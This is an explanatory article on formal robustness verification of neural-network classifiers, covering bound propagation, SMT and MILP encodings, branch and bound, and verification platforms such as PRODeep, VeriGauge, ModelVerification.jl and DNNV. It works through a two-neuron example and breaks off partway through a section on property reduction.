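# Platforms that combine verification tools to check the robustness of deep neural networks

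## The robustness question and the methods that answer it

A neural network is a function that passes a list of numbers through successive layers of simple arithmetic units, or neurons. It learns its numerical weights from training examples. Many networks are classifiers, which take an input such as the pixels of an image, compute a score for every possible class, and output the class with the highest score. A small change to the input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, can change the output class. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) mentions a lightly vandalised stop sign that a self-driving car misses, and malware that gets past a detector after a minor edit.

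Testing can find adversarial examples but cannot show that none exist. A robustness verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to prove or refute the property. Dozens of verifiers exist, and they differ widely in speed, precision and the networks they accept. Since none is best on every network, research groups have built platforms that give several verifiers a common interface and decide which to run and how. The verifiers and solvers that a platform calls are its back-ends. Whether a second back-end adds anything depends on what the first can prove and how much computation it needs.

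### Local robustness

Take a network with a score f_j for each class j, an input x that the network puts in class y, and a distance ε. The network is locally robust at x if every input x′ with

max over i of |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε

also receives class y. The quantity on the left is the L-infinity distance, the largest change to any single coordinate. For an image, it lets every pixel move by up to ε, all at the same time, so the permitted inputs fill a box with x at its centre. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, connect the popularity of this distance to an early attack, the fast gradient sign method, which limits its changes in the same way. It also suits solvers, because a handful of linear inequalities describes a box.

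The definition covers one input at a time, and whether the network is robust at that input can depend on ε. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested five inputs of a network for aircraft collision avoidance. At one of them, their tool found a counterexample, meaning a permitted input on which the network breaks the property, for ε = 0.05, but proved robustness for ε = 0.025. They also formulated a global version, which compares two copies of the network on all pairs of nearby inputs, but could prove it only on small networks. The user has to choose ε. Meng and colleagues observe that a result for a negligible ε is little evidence of real robustness, while with a large ε the altered input may truly belong to a different class.

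The definition is easier to work with as a search. For each rival class j, let the margin be

m_j(x′) = f_j(x′) − f_y(x′).

A counterexample is then a point in the box where some rival has a positive margin, and the network is robust when no such point exists. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use this form directly: they give a solver the constraints that a counterexample would satisfy, and if the constraints have no solution, the network is robust at x. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, prefer optimisation. They append layers to the network so that it outputs a single number, here the true class's lead over its strongest rival, and ask whether the minimum of that number over the box is positive. (The two papers differ on ties. Bunel and colleagues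 require the true class to win outright, whereas Tjeng and colleagues look only for inputs where it loses.)

A verifier can prove the property by showing that every rival margin has an upper bound below zero, or refute it by finding one point where a rival margin is positive. Neither requires computing the exact minimum.

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. For each instance, a verifier returns a verdict of holds, violated or unknown. Many tools print "unsat" for holds and "sat" for violated because they search for an input that satisfies the counterexample constraints.

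A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance of the kind it supports. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier, like an incomplete one, resolves only a fraction of its queries under a time limit, although a longer limit raises the fraction. Meng and colleagues define completeness differently, as the absence of false alarms, so a method that overlooks violations can count as complete in their sense but not in the sense used here.

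### A network with two neurons

Most verifiers were first designed for networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, z, and outputs h = max(0, z). It passes z along unchanged when z is positive (on) and outputs zero otherwise (off). If the on-or-off state of every neuron is fixed, the whole network becomes a linear function. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising a linear function under linear constraints, can then find the largest margin quickly.

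Verification is difficult because n neurons allow up to 2^n combinations of states. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding such properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof converts any formula of 3-SAT, a classic hard problem in logic, into a ReLU network and a property so that a suitable input exists exactly when the formula has a solution. No known algorithm is fast on all problems in this class, and a verifier that does well on one family of networks may do badly on another.

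A very small network is enough to show how the methods differ. It has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two classes:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- class A scores the constant c
- class B scores h1 + h2

Both inputs lie in [−1, 1], which gives the box with ε = 1 around the point (0, 0). At that point B's score is 0, so the network outputs A for any positive c. The network is robust on this box if h1 + h2 never exceeds c there.

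The true maximum is 2. With both neurons on, the sum is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1. With one on, it is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, and with both off it is 0. None of these exceeds 2 in the box. The property therefore holds for c = 5, 3.5 and 2.5, and fails for c = 1.5. Proving it takes more work as c approaches 2 from above.

### Attacks

An attack searches for a counterexample and does not try to prove robustness. Many attacks use the gradient to find the direction in which a rival's margin grows fastest, then step that way while staying inside the box. For example, suppose c = 1.5 and the attack starts at (0.5, 0). Both neurons are on there and B's score equals 2·x1 nearby, so the attack increases x1 until it reaches the edge of the box at (1, 0). There, h1 = h2 = 1, B scores 2, and A loses. Running the network once on this input confirms the counterexample.

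If the attack starts at (−0.5, 0) instead, both neurons are off, so B's score is flat and the gradient is zero. The attack cannot move, even though the counterexample still exists. A failed attack therefore does not prove that a network is robust. Tjeng and colleagues note that several published defences appeared to work against the attacks of their time but later failed against new ones.

Bunel and colleagues classify attacks as unsound, meaning that they can only refute a property. An attack that returns "unknown" after a failed search makes no false claim, but reading that result as "holds" would be unsound. Attacks are incomplete in any case, because they can never settle an instance on which the property is true.

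### Interval and linear bounds

Bound propagation computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer, and checks whether the limits on the output rule out a counterexample.

The simplest version uses intervals. In the example, x1 + x2 lies in [−2, 2], so h1 lies in [0, 2]. The same range holds for h2, so B can score at most 4. This proves the property for c = 5 with a few additions. For c = 3.5, the result is "unknown" because the bound of 4 is more than 3.5.

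The limit of 4 is loose because interval arithmetic does not track how h1 and h2 depend on the same inputs. The neuron h1 reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1), and h2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), so no input brings both to 2.

Linear bound propagation keeps the dependence on the inputs. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines, and over the range l ≤ z ≤ u, with l negative and u positive, the tightest straight line above the ReLU is

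h ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2 this becomes h ≤ (z + 2)/2. Adding the bounds for both neurons gives

h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, which does not happen with intervals, and the new limit of 3 proves the property for c = 3.5. In deeper networks, the method also needs a line below each ReLU, because a later layer may multiply a neuron's output by a negative weight.

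Some linear relaxations are weaker than this one. Bunel and colleagues compare the constraints above, which come from the verifier Planet, with the weaker ones in Reluplex, the tool of Katz and colleagues. Reluplex caps each uncertain neuron at h ≤ u, which gives a bound of 4 on the two-neuron network, the same as intervals. The better bounds can still take little computation. One scheme that Bunel and colleagues adopt needs about as much per bound as a single backward pass through the network.

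For c = 2.5 even the linear bound fails, because 3 is more than 2.5. One maximum of the relaxed problem is at (1, 0), where the lines allow B a score of 3 but the real network gives it only 2. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls such a point a spurious counterexample. Bound propagation is sound, since its limits always contain the true values, but it is incomplete. Meng and colleagues add that precision loss accumulates from layer to layer, so a method that works well on a shallow network can fail on a deep one.

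### Exact encodings

A verifier can also encode the ReLU exactly, rather than approximate it, and leave a solver to handle the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Verifiers have used two kinds of solver for this.

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine logical search with arithmetic. Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018) describe the usual loop in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*. The solver replaces each inequality with a true-or-false symbol and looks for truth values that satisfy the logical skeleton of the formula. It then checks whether the corresponding inequalities are consistent. If they conflict, it records the conflict as a new constraint and tries again. A ReLU with input z and output h adds a choice to the skeleton, because either z ≤ 0 and h = 0, or z > 0 and h = z. Each ReLU therefore doubles the number of combinations, so two neurons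 produce four and the 300 neurons of an aircraft network produce 2^300.

Reluplex postpones the either-or for as long as it can. It treats z and h as separate variables, lets them disagree for a while, and repairs the disagreements one by one. Suppose c = 1.5 and every variable starts at zero. The counterexample needs h1 + h2 of at least 1.5 (strictly more, to beat A), so one possible run goes like this:

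1. Raise h1 to 1.5. Now h1 disagrees with z1, which is still 0.
2. Raise z1 to 1.5. This requires x1 + x2 = 1.5, so set x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5.
3. These inputs make z2 = 0.5, so set h2 = 0.5.

The assignment now satisfies all the constraints, B scores 2, and (1, 0.5) is a counterexample. The solver found it without splitting any neuron into its two cases, on and off. When c = 2.5, no assignment can satisfy all the constraints, and the solver may have to split a neuron to establish that. Katz and colleagues' implementation splits a neuron only after repairing it five times.

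In 2017 tests, delaying case splits made Reluplex much faster than general SMT solvers. On eight simple queries about two of the aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. Proving robustness could take much longer. At one input, the proof took 6 seconds for ε = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for ε = 0.1.

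Mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP, gets rid of the either-or with a variable a that may only be 0 or 1. For a neuron of the example, with z between −2 and 2, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a, h ≤ z + 2(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces h to 0, and setting a = 1 forces h to equal z. A solver that maximises h1 + h2 under these constraints finds a maximum of 2, which settles both c = 2.5 and c = 1.5. The linear bound also follows from this encoding. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, adding the two upper constraints cancels the a terms and leaves 2h ≤ z + 2, the same line as before.

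Bounds remain important inside an exact method. If they show that z never changes sign in the box, the neuron is stable and needs no variable a. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a classifier of handwritten digits trained for robustness. Verification took 3.5 seconds on average with bounds computed over the small box around each image, and 58 seconds with bounds computed over all valid images. The average search tree grew from about 2 nodes to about 650. Their method handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one digit classifier with ε = 0.1, it resolved the entire test set, finding adversarial examples for 4.38% of the images and proving the rest robust. It could handle such large networks in large part because many neurons were stable, so a network's size alone does not reliably indicate how hard it is to verify.

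SMT and MILP encodings of ReLU networks are sound and complete in theory, but their implementations can introduce rounding errors. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed, measured the accumulated error during the computation, and acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) cites work that exploited numerical weaknesses in a MILP solver, and contrasts that solver with bound-propagation verifiers that account for rounding in their bounds. In a particular implementation, a method that is exact in theory may therefore be less trustworthy than bound propagation.

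### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines bound propagation, which is fast but can be inconclusive, with exact encodings, which in principle always reach an answer but can take hours. It first bounds the whole problem and, if the result is inconclusive, splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. It closes any case whose bound rules out a counterexample, and stops when every case is closed or one yields a real counterexample.

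For c = 2.5 the two-neuron network needs two splits:

```
whole box: B ≤ 3, undecided
├── h1 off: B ≤ 2, closed
└── h1 on:  B ≤ 3, undecided
    ├── h2 off: B ≤ 2, closed
    └── h2 on:  B ≤ 2, closed
```

With h1 off, only h2 contributes, and its line is at most (2 + 2)/2 = 2. With h1 on, the sum is at most (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2, which still reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1), so the first split does not improve the bound on that side. Splitting h2 as well removes the last approximation. The sum becomes 2·x1 when h2 is on and x1 + x2 when it is off, and neither exceeds 2. Every case is below 2.5, so the property holds.

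The other way to branch is to cut the box by halving the range of x1, then recompute all bounds. For x1 between −1 and 0 the linear bound on B falls to 4/3, and for x1 between 0 and 1 it falls to 8/3, which is still slightly too high. Halving that second range gives 1.8 on [0, 0.5] and 2.4 on [0.5, 1], which completes the proof, again with three closed cases. This approach is attractive because each cut tightens the bounds on every neuron at once, but it scales badly with the number of inputs. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting highly effective on small problems with few inputs and often inadequate on large networks. For convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, they developed a quick-to-compute rule for choosing which ReLU to split.

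They also showed that branch and bound is a broader category than it looks, since it includes both Reluplex and Planet. Each has a rule for splitting ReLUs, a relaxation that supplies bounds, and an order for visiting the cases. Several verifiers with different names thus vary the same few components. This suggests that the components can be recombined, but also that two back-ends with different names may fail on the same instances.

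Much of the later progress has come from bounds that are faster to compute. *Fast and Complete* (2020) recounts that the established procedure solved a linear program for every case, and proposes computing the bounds with fast incomplete verifiers run massively in parallel. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes an algorithm of this kind that selects cases in batches to keep a graphics processor busy. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that a plain bound-propagation pass cannot take into account the condition that a split imposes. If a case requires x1 + x2 to be negative, the pass may still compute its bound over the whole box. The verifier β-CROWN addresses this by adding a penalty for violating the condition and tuning the penalty's weight, β, to make the bound as tight as possible.

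Branch and bound is sound when its bounds are sound. For ReLU networks it is also complete if the bounding step is exact once every neuron's state is fixed, because there are only finitely many combinations of states to check. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, so a run may reach its time limit without an answer.

### Why platforms combine back-ends

On the two-neuron network the methods return these verdicts:

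| Method | c = 5 | c = 3.5 | c = 2.5 | c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | unknown | unknown | unknown | violated, if the search succeeds |
| Intervals | holds | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Linear bounds | holds | holds | unknown | unknown |
| SMT, MILP or branch and bound | holds | holds | holds | violated |

For a network with two neurons, the method in the last row is enough. On a large network it may time out, and much of its work is avoidable. In this example, an attack and a pass of interval arithmetic settle c = 1.5 and c = 5, linear bounds settle c = 3.5, and only c = 2.5 needs a split. Katz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, on eight queries. It solved three within about a second each and timed out on the others, which its logs confirmed were the queries that required case splitting. These results are a reason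 to run the faster methods first and use the slower ones only on the queries that remain.

It is not by itself a reason to use two expensive methods side by side, which helps only if they succeed on different instances. The evidence for this is empirical. Bunel and colleagues' results on input and ReLU splitting suggest this, and a later comparison across 79 networks measured how much verifiers complement each other.

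Another reason to combine verifiers is that many support only some kinds of network. Of the 39 works in the survey by Meng and colleagues, 23 support ReLU as their only activation function, and 13 support ReLU and the smooth functions sigmoid and tanh. A user with a sigmoid network therefore can't use most of them. The tools also depend on different software. Planet takes networks from Caffe, CROWN from TensorFlow and VeriNet from PyTorch, while MIPVerify, the tool of Tjeng and colleagues, is written for Julia and NNV for MATLAB. Trying a second verifier could mean converting the network and restating the property. The common formats ONNX, for networks, and VNN-LIB, for properties, are meant to remove this work.

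Each additional back-end also brings its own errors. If a platform accepts the first conclusive verdict from any back-end, it will give a wrong answer whenever an unsound one incorrectly returns "holds" first, even if all the others are sound.

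## PRODeep, VeriGauge and ModelVerification.jl: many algorithms in one code base

The most direct way to combine verifiers is to put them all into one program. The methods then share the code that reads the network, and one method can use bounds that another has computed. Three platforms work this way, each with a different emphasis. PRODeep lets methods speed each other up, VeriGauge compares many methods on the same networks, and ModelVerification.jl lets the user assemble a verifier from interchangeable parts. The drawback is that developers have to reimplement methods that other groups have published, and a new version may be slower or less precise than the original.

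### Passing bounds from one method to another

*PRODeep* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) is a short paper that presents the platform of the same name. It appeared at ESEC/FSE, a software engineering conference. According to the abstract, the platform includes constraint-based, abstraction-based and optimisation-based algorithms in a modular architecture, which makes them easy to compare and combine. Several of the same researchers then wrote a longer article about methods they had built into PRODeep, *Enhancing Robustness Verification for Deep Neural Networks via Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Li and colleagues). The details and results below come from that article.

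The article's abstraction-based methods are a form of bound propagation. The user chooses a family of geometric shapes, called an abstract domain, and the tool encloses everything a layer can output in one shape from that family. Using boxes is the same as the interval arithmetic described in the previous section. Zonotopes, which are centrally symmetric shapes with flat faces, also capture some of the dependence between neurons, but they need more memory.

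AI2 was the first verifier to apply this approach to neural networks. Yang and colleagues wrote their own version, AI2-r, using geometric operations from the Apron and ELINA libraries. They then added symbolic propagation, which stores each neuron's value as a formula in terms of earlier neurons as well as a range. If the range shows that a ReLU is always on, the formula passes through it unchanged.

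For example, suppose that in the two-neuron network from the previous section, x1 lies in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.5, 0.5]. Then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie in [0, 1.5], so neither ReLU changes its input. Interval arithmetic adds the two upper limits and bounds class B's score by 3. Symbolic propagation adds the formulas, gets 2·x1, and bounds the score by 2, which is exact. On the original box, where each neuron can be on or off, symbolic propagation would not tighten the bound, because it has no formula to pass through a ReLU that could be in either state.

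Yang and colleagues tested this on classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Seven were fully connected networks with 60 to 1,800 hidden neurons, and two were convolutional networks with 12,412 and 89,572 neurons. The property they checked allowed only pixels with brightness of at least 1 − δ to change, and only to become brighter, for δ from 0.1 to 0.6. Darker pixels could not change, so a proof for δ = 0.3 is a much weaker result than a proof for the usual box of radius ε = 0.3, in which every pixel can change by up to 0.3.

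The measure of precision was the width of the computed output ranges, as a percentage of the width from AI2-r with boxes. On a network with 600 hidden neurons, AI2-r with zonotopes reduced the width to about 35%, and symbolic propagation reduced it to 3.3%. AI2's own way to gain precision is to track up to 32 shapes at once. In AI2-r, this reduced the width to about 18% with the better type of zonotope, but took roughly 32 times the time and memory of a single shape. Planet, the solver-based verifier from the previous section, produced the tightest ranges, at 0.15%, but did not finish within an hour on the network with 1,800 neurons.

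Symbolic propagation gave identical ranges with boxes and zonotopes on all seven fully connected networks, so a user could choose boxes to save memory. On the smaller convolutional network, which also contains max-pooling layers, zonotopes were better (7.6% against 21.8%). On the larger one, zonotopes ran out of memory and only boxes finished.

Tighter ranges also determine the on/off state of more neurons, so a solver has fewer cases to check. For one image and δ = 0.1, AI2-r with zonotopes determined the state of 782 of the 1,200 neurons in the second-largest fully connected network, while symbolic propagation determined the state of 1,176.

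To measure how much the bounds help a solver, Yang and colleagues passed them to Reluplex. They used one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with the same five inputs and five distances as Katz and colleagues. Computing the bounds took less than a second per query. The times below are totals over the five distances, in seconds.

| Input | Reluplex alone | Reluplex with bounds |
|---|---|---|
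| 1 | 879 | 368 |
| 2 | 8,451 | 412 |
| 3 | 1,615 | 115 |
| 4 | 1,831 | 483 |
| 5 | 20,216 | 3,698 |
| Total | 32,992 | 5,076 |

The combination was 6.5 times as fast overall, cutting the total time from 9.16 hours to 1.41. Most of the saving came from long proofs of robustness. For example, the time for the second input at ε = 0.1 fell from 6,513 seconds to 141. Two queries that ended in a counterexample became slightly slower, one going from 39 to 45 seconds and the other from 5 to 7.

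On one of the 25 queries, the fourth input at ε = 0.05, Reluplex alone returned "violated" but Reluplex with bounds returned "holds". Yang and colleagues suggest in a footnote that floating-point error may be responsible, but they do not say which verdict is correct. They add that Planet is exposed to such errors too, because it relies on the same linear programming solver as Reluplex. Running the network on the reported counterexample would be a good first check, since a real counterexample would show that "holds" is false. Passing bounds between methods can also introduce errors, because a bound that is slightly too tight can exclude a real counterexample before the solver starts and lead the solver to return "holds" incorrectly.

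### A quick filter for many inputs

PRODeep also includes a method that does most of its work once per network. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a network's output can change: if the input moves by a distance r, the vector of scores moves by at most L·r. Both distances here are Euclidean, the ordinary straight-line kind. Let g be the gap between the highest score and the second highest. A rival can win only if its rise and the winner's fall add up to at least g. When the whole vector moves by at most L·r, those two changes add up to at most √2·L·r. The class therefore cannot change as long as

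r < g / (√2·L).

In the article's small example, the scores are 0.761 and −1.238 and L is 2.303, which gives a safe radius of 0.613. A similar formula applies to the L-infinity distance.

Yang and colleagues computed L with other researchers' code, which uses semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices. Once L is known, checking each new input takes one run of the network and some arithmetic. They checked 10,000 digit images at twenty distances each on six small networks with sigmoid or tanh neurons. Each network took between 25 and 59 seconds in total, most of it spent computing L.

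The Lipschitz method's radii are conservative. For three images on the 1,800-neuron network, it proved robustness up to ε of 0.0016 to 0.0024, while symbolic propagation reached 0.004 to 0.008. On a network with 14 layers of 500 neurons, the computed Lipschitz constant was about 5 × 10¹² even with the more precise of two settings, so the safe radius would be practically zero. Yang and colleagues therefore propose the method as a filter that settles the easy inputs in a large batch and leaves the rest to a more precise method. This is a sensible use, but the filter will settle few inputs on a deep network unless the network's constant is unusually small.

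### Comparing methods on the same networks

PRODeep's experiments involve a handful of methods. Finding out which methods work best on which networks requires comparing many more of them under the same conditions. Li, Xie and Li (2020) built an open-source toolbox, VeriGauge, for this purpose and describe it in their survey *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"). It covers more than 20 approaches to verification and to robust training (training a network so that a verifier can later prove it robust). They offer it as both a set of reference implementations and a benchmark.

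Sharing code matters for this kind of comparison because many verifiers build on the same intermediate results. For instance, the precision of a linear bound depends on the limits computed for earlier layers. Li and colleagues note that if the methods start from the same intermediate limits, general linear inequalities give tighter bounds than zonotopes, and a full linear program gives tighter bounds still. With separate tools, one method might produce tighter bounds only because it started from better limits.

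Li and colleagues mainly measure certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a verifier proves robust at a given distance. This measure treats "violated" and "unknown" alike, since neither is a proof of robustness. To estimate how many robust inputs a verifier may fail to certify, they compare its certified accuracy with an upper limit, the share of inputs on which a gradient attack fails. The gap between the two figures is the share of inputs whose robustness is undecided.

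Complete verifiers gave the best results on small networks but were too slow on larger ones. There, verifiers based on linear bounds usually did best, and most other methods proved almost nothing. Even so, the robustness that linear bounds could prove was well below the upper limit set by the attack. Methods that use semidefinite programming to bound the margin directly were tighter than plain linear programs but took too long. Li and colleagues report that these methods need several hours to a day on a network with about a thousand neurons, where complete or linear methods can finish within minutes.

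Based on these findings, they recommend MILP for small networks without robust training, and branch and bound or a linear relaxation that treats several neurons together for small and medium ones. None of these methods finished within a day per input on large networks, so only interval bounds and other loose methods remain, and these usually prove only a trivial radius.

The way a network was trained can matter as much as its size. One robust training method, CROWN-IBP, adjusts the network so that interval bounds and the linear bounds of the verifier CROWN become tight. On networks trained this way, the verifiers that use these bounds proved many inputs robust, and the others failed. Li and colleagues explain that each training method encourages the property its own verifier relies on, and that a mismatched verifier often reports poor robustness for a robust network. Having several back-ends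 therefore helps users who don't know how a network was trained, because they cannot tell in advance which verifier will suit it. Rankings of verifiers also depend on which networks are in the benchmark.

VeriGauge also includes probabilistic methods, which Li and colleagues evaluate separately because they give a different kind of guarantee. These methods add random noise to the input many times and output the class that the network predicts most often. The guarantee applies to this noisy classifier rather than the original network, and it is correct only with high probability, such as 99.9%. It is therefore weaker than a "holds" verdict from a sound verifier. However, these methods need only the network's predictions, and they can handle images from ImageNet, a large photo collection on which no deterministic method for ordinary networks proved anything.

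The survey also has a leaderboard of published results up to August 2022, each combining a training method with a verifier. For MNIST digits at ε = 0.3, the best certified accuracy was 93.20%. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 40.06% at ε = 8/255, although ordinary accuracy on that set was above 90%. These figures come from the original papers, so they weren't measured under the controlled conditions of the toolbox experiments.

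### One search loop with interchangeable parts

ModelVerification.jl, a toolbox in the programming language Julia by Wei, Marzari and colleagues (2024), combines methods at a finer level. It is designed around branch and bound. Bunel and colleagues had observed that many verifiers differ only in a few components of that procedure, and the toolbox lets the user choose each one separately. A search method picks the next unsettled regions of the input, a propagation method encloses the outputs they can produce, and a split method divides any region that remains undecided.

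In the article's sample program, the user specifies the network, a box of inputs and a box of safe outputs. The search is breadth-first, runs for at most ten rounds and processes one region at a time. The split method cuts a region in half. The user can switch to a different verifier by changing only the propagation method. Julia makes this easier because it selects the version of a function from the types of its arguments, which lets different methods use the same function names.

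The available methods include interval bounds, CROWN, α,β-CROWN, zonotopes, star sets (another family of shapes) and MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier. Wei and colleagues implement them in Julia and use the existing LazySets library for the geometry. The toolbox converts networks from ONNX, PyTorch and Keras to the format of Flux, a Julia machine-learning library, and accepts properties in VNN-LIB. It also includes gradient attacks and can display the enclosing shape after each layer.

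The main reason for putting all this in one code base was to cover more kinds of network. According to Wei and colleagues, α,β-CROWN did not at the time support neural ordinary differential equations, networks whose internal state changes continuously according to an equation. The MATLAB tool NNV 2.0 supported them but not residual networks, in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past the layer and add it back later. A user with both kinds of network would have needed two tools in two programming languages.

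Wei and colleagues report two experiments. In the first, they placed a black square of 6 × 6 pixels at a random position on each of 100 CIFAR-10 images and checked two residual networks with a zonotope method for images. The toolbox settled every case:

| Network | Holds | Violated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet2b | 54 | 46 | 93.51 s |
| ResNet4b | 72 | 28 | 1,086.40 s |

The toolbox represents changes like occlusion by a set that contains all blends of some given images, so this is not local robustness as defined earlier. With two images, an original and an occluded copy, the set is only a line segment. A box of radius ε around a CIFAR-10 image lets 3,072 numbers vary independently, which is usually much harder to verify. The absence of "unknown" verdicts is therefore only weak evidence of how the toolbox would perform on such boxes.

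The second experiment used one property of the aircraft system on 45 networks with about 13,000 parameters each. ModelVerification.jl took 3.34 seconds on average, compared with 8.37 for α,β-CROWN, 9.12 for PyRAT and 13.60 for Marabou. Wei and colleagues ran only their own toolbox, following the set-up of the 2023 verification competition, and took the other tools' times from that competition. The networks are small and there is only one property, so these times don't show that the toolbox is faster in general. They also don't show how well its version of α,β-CROWN matches the original, because the experiments do not compare the two directly.

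### New versions or the original code

That missing comparison matters because a user who selects "α,β-CROWN" from a menu expects the speed and precision of the original tool. Both depend on many implementation details, including how the code uses a graphics processor. Wei and colleagues list better use of graphics processors and more branching methods as future work.

A reimplemented algorithm can be much slower than the original, as an earlier Julia toolbox, NeuralVerification.jl, shows. Lu (2019), writing for the technology outlet Synced, listed 17 methods in it, grouped into five families and including Reluplex, Planet and MIPVerify. Wei and colleagues explain that it was built to teach the algorithms, so its code was easy to read but slow. A student can use it to learn how Reluplex differs from Planet. But if one of them runs faster there, the cause may be how the Julia code was written,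 and the result may not hold for the original tools.

AI2-r works well as an experimental control. It uses the same shapes and libraries as symbolic propagation, so Yang and colleagues can attribute the gain in precision to the one thing they changed. But AI2 was no longer the best available method. In the documentation for *ERAN*, a later tool from ETH Zurich, the developers ask researchers to compare against ERAN because it subsumes AI2. ERAN includes DeepPoly, a set of linear bounds that Yang and colleagues rank as more precise than zonotopes but leave out of their experiments. They show that symbolic propagation improves on AI2-r, but they don't test whether it improves on the best bound propagation of its time.

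A single code base also makes some errors harder to notice. If the shared code misreads a layer, every method in the platform verifies the same wrong network, and all of them may agree on a false verdict. Tools written independently are less likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement is better evidence. Yang and colleagues found the conflict only because they ran Reluplex both with and without the added bounds. A platform that ran only the faster combination would have returned "holds" with no sign of a problem.

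The alternative is to leave each verifier in its original code and translate the network and property into a form it accepts. *DNNV* (2021) describes a framework of this kind, which raised verifiers' support for existing benchmarks from 30% to 74%. This avoids porting the algorithms, and their developers' updates reach the platform more easily. But a separate program usually returns only a verdict and perhaps a counterexample, not the limits on individual neurons that PRODeep passed along to get its 6.5-fold gain. The original tools are safer for a user who mainly wants a second verdict, while a shared code base is more useful to a researcher who wants to change part of a method or feed its intermediate results to another.

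## DNNV and VNN-LIB: one problem statement for many verifiers

A DNNV user specifies the network and the property once, names a verifier, and gets back a verdict in a standard form. The tool supported 13 verifiers when David Shriver, Sebastian Elbaum and Matthew Dwyer of the University of Virginia presented it in 2021 at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification.

At that time almost every verifier had its own input format. According to *DNNV*, Reluplex and Neurify each had their own network format and kept the properties in their source code, so checking a new property required editing and recompiling the verifier. Planet shared a format with two branch-and-bound tools, BaB and BaBSB. Several newer tools read ONNX, which describes a network as a graph of operations such as matrix multiplication, convolution and ReLU, but each accepted only part of the format. ERAN accepted 22 operations,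 nnenum 15, and Marabou and VeriNet 12 each, while DNNV accepts 31.

### Writing the query

Take a network N with two inputs and three classes, numbered 0, 1 and 2. It puts the input (0.5, 0.2) in class 0, and the user wants to know whether it is locally robust there for ε = 0.1. DNNV's property language, DNNP, is embedded in Python, so the query is a short Python program:

```
from dnnv.properties import *
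import numpy as np

N = Network("N")
x = np.array([[0.5, 0.2]])
e = Parameter("epsilon", type=float)

Forall(
    x_,
    Implies(
        (x - e) <= x_ <= (x + e),
        argmax(N(x_)) == argmax(N(x)),
    ),
)
```

Here x is the fixed input and x_ stands for any input at all. The first line inside `Implies` describes the box, and the second requires the network to give x_ the same class as x. The program contains neither the value of ε nor the location of the network, which the user supplies on the command line:

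```
dnnv robust.dnnp --network N net.onnx --eran --prop.epsilon=0.1
```

Replacing `--eran` with the name of another verifier sends it the same query. DNNV doesn't choose a verifier for the user.

Because DNNP is embedded in Python, a property can reuse the code that prepared the training data, which prevents a common kind of mistake. The main example in *DNNV* takes an image from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and normalises it by subtracting 0.2860 from each pixel and dividing by 0.3530. The network receives only the normalised values, so ε must be divided by 0.3530 too. A change of 0.1 in brightness becomes a change of about 0.283 in the network's input. A user who forgot to rescale ε would check a box about a third as wide as intended, and every verifier could correctly return "holds" for that box even if the property failed in the intended one.

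### Simplifying the network

DNNV next rewrites the network to use operations that more verifiers accept. The most useful rewrite removes batch normalisation, a step that shifts and rescales the values between two layers. Many verifiers don't support it. A convolution or fully connected layer also just multiplies and adds, so DNNV can merge batch normalisation into that layer.

For a single neuron, suppose the layer computes z = 3x + 1 and batch normalisation then computes

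4·(z − 1)/2 + 5.

Substituting for z gives 6x + 5. DNNV stores 6 and 5 as the new weight and constant and deletes the normalisation step. This lets Neurify and Marabou run on networks they would otherwise reject.

DNNV has six further rewrites. One deletes operations that do nothing, which export tools sometimes leave behind. Others merge a multiplication with the addition that follows it, merge neighbouring layers that have no activation function between them, or fold the padding around an image into the next convolution. The last moves activation functions ahead of steps that only reshape the data, so that the later translation code has fewer patterns to handle.

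The rewritten network computes the same function as the original in exact arithmetic, but floating-point rounding of the merged weights can make the network the verifier analyses differ very slightly from the one the user runs. This difference matters only when two scores are almost equal for some input in the box.

### Reducing a three-class property

Some verifiers accept only one form of property. MIPVerify needs a local robustness property, and Reluplex needs limits on the output values. DNNV therefore converts a general property into one or more problems in the form the verifier accepts. To do this, it adds two small layers to the end of the network, which turn any condition on the outputs into a comparison of two numbers.

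The three scores are y0, y1 and y2, and class 0 wins ties. The property requires y0 ≥ y1 and y0 ≥ y2 for every input in the box.

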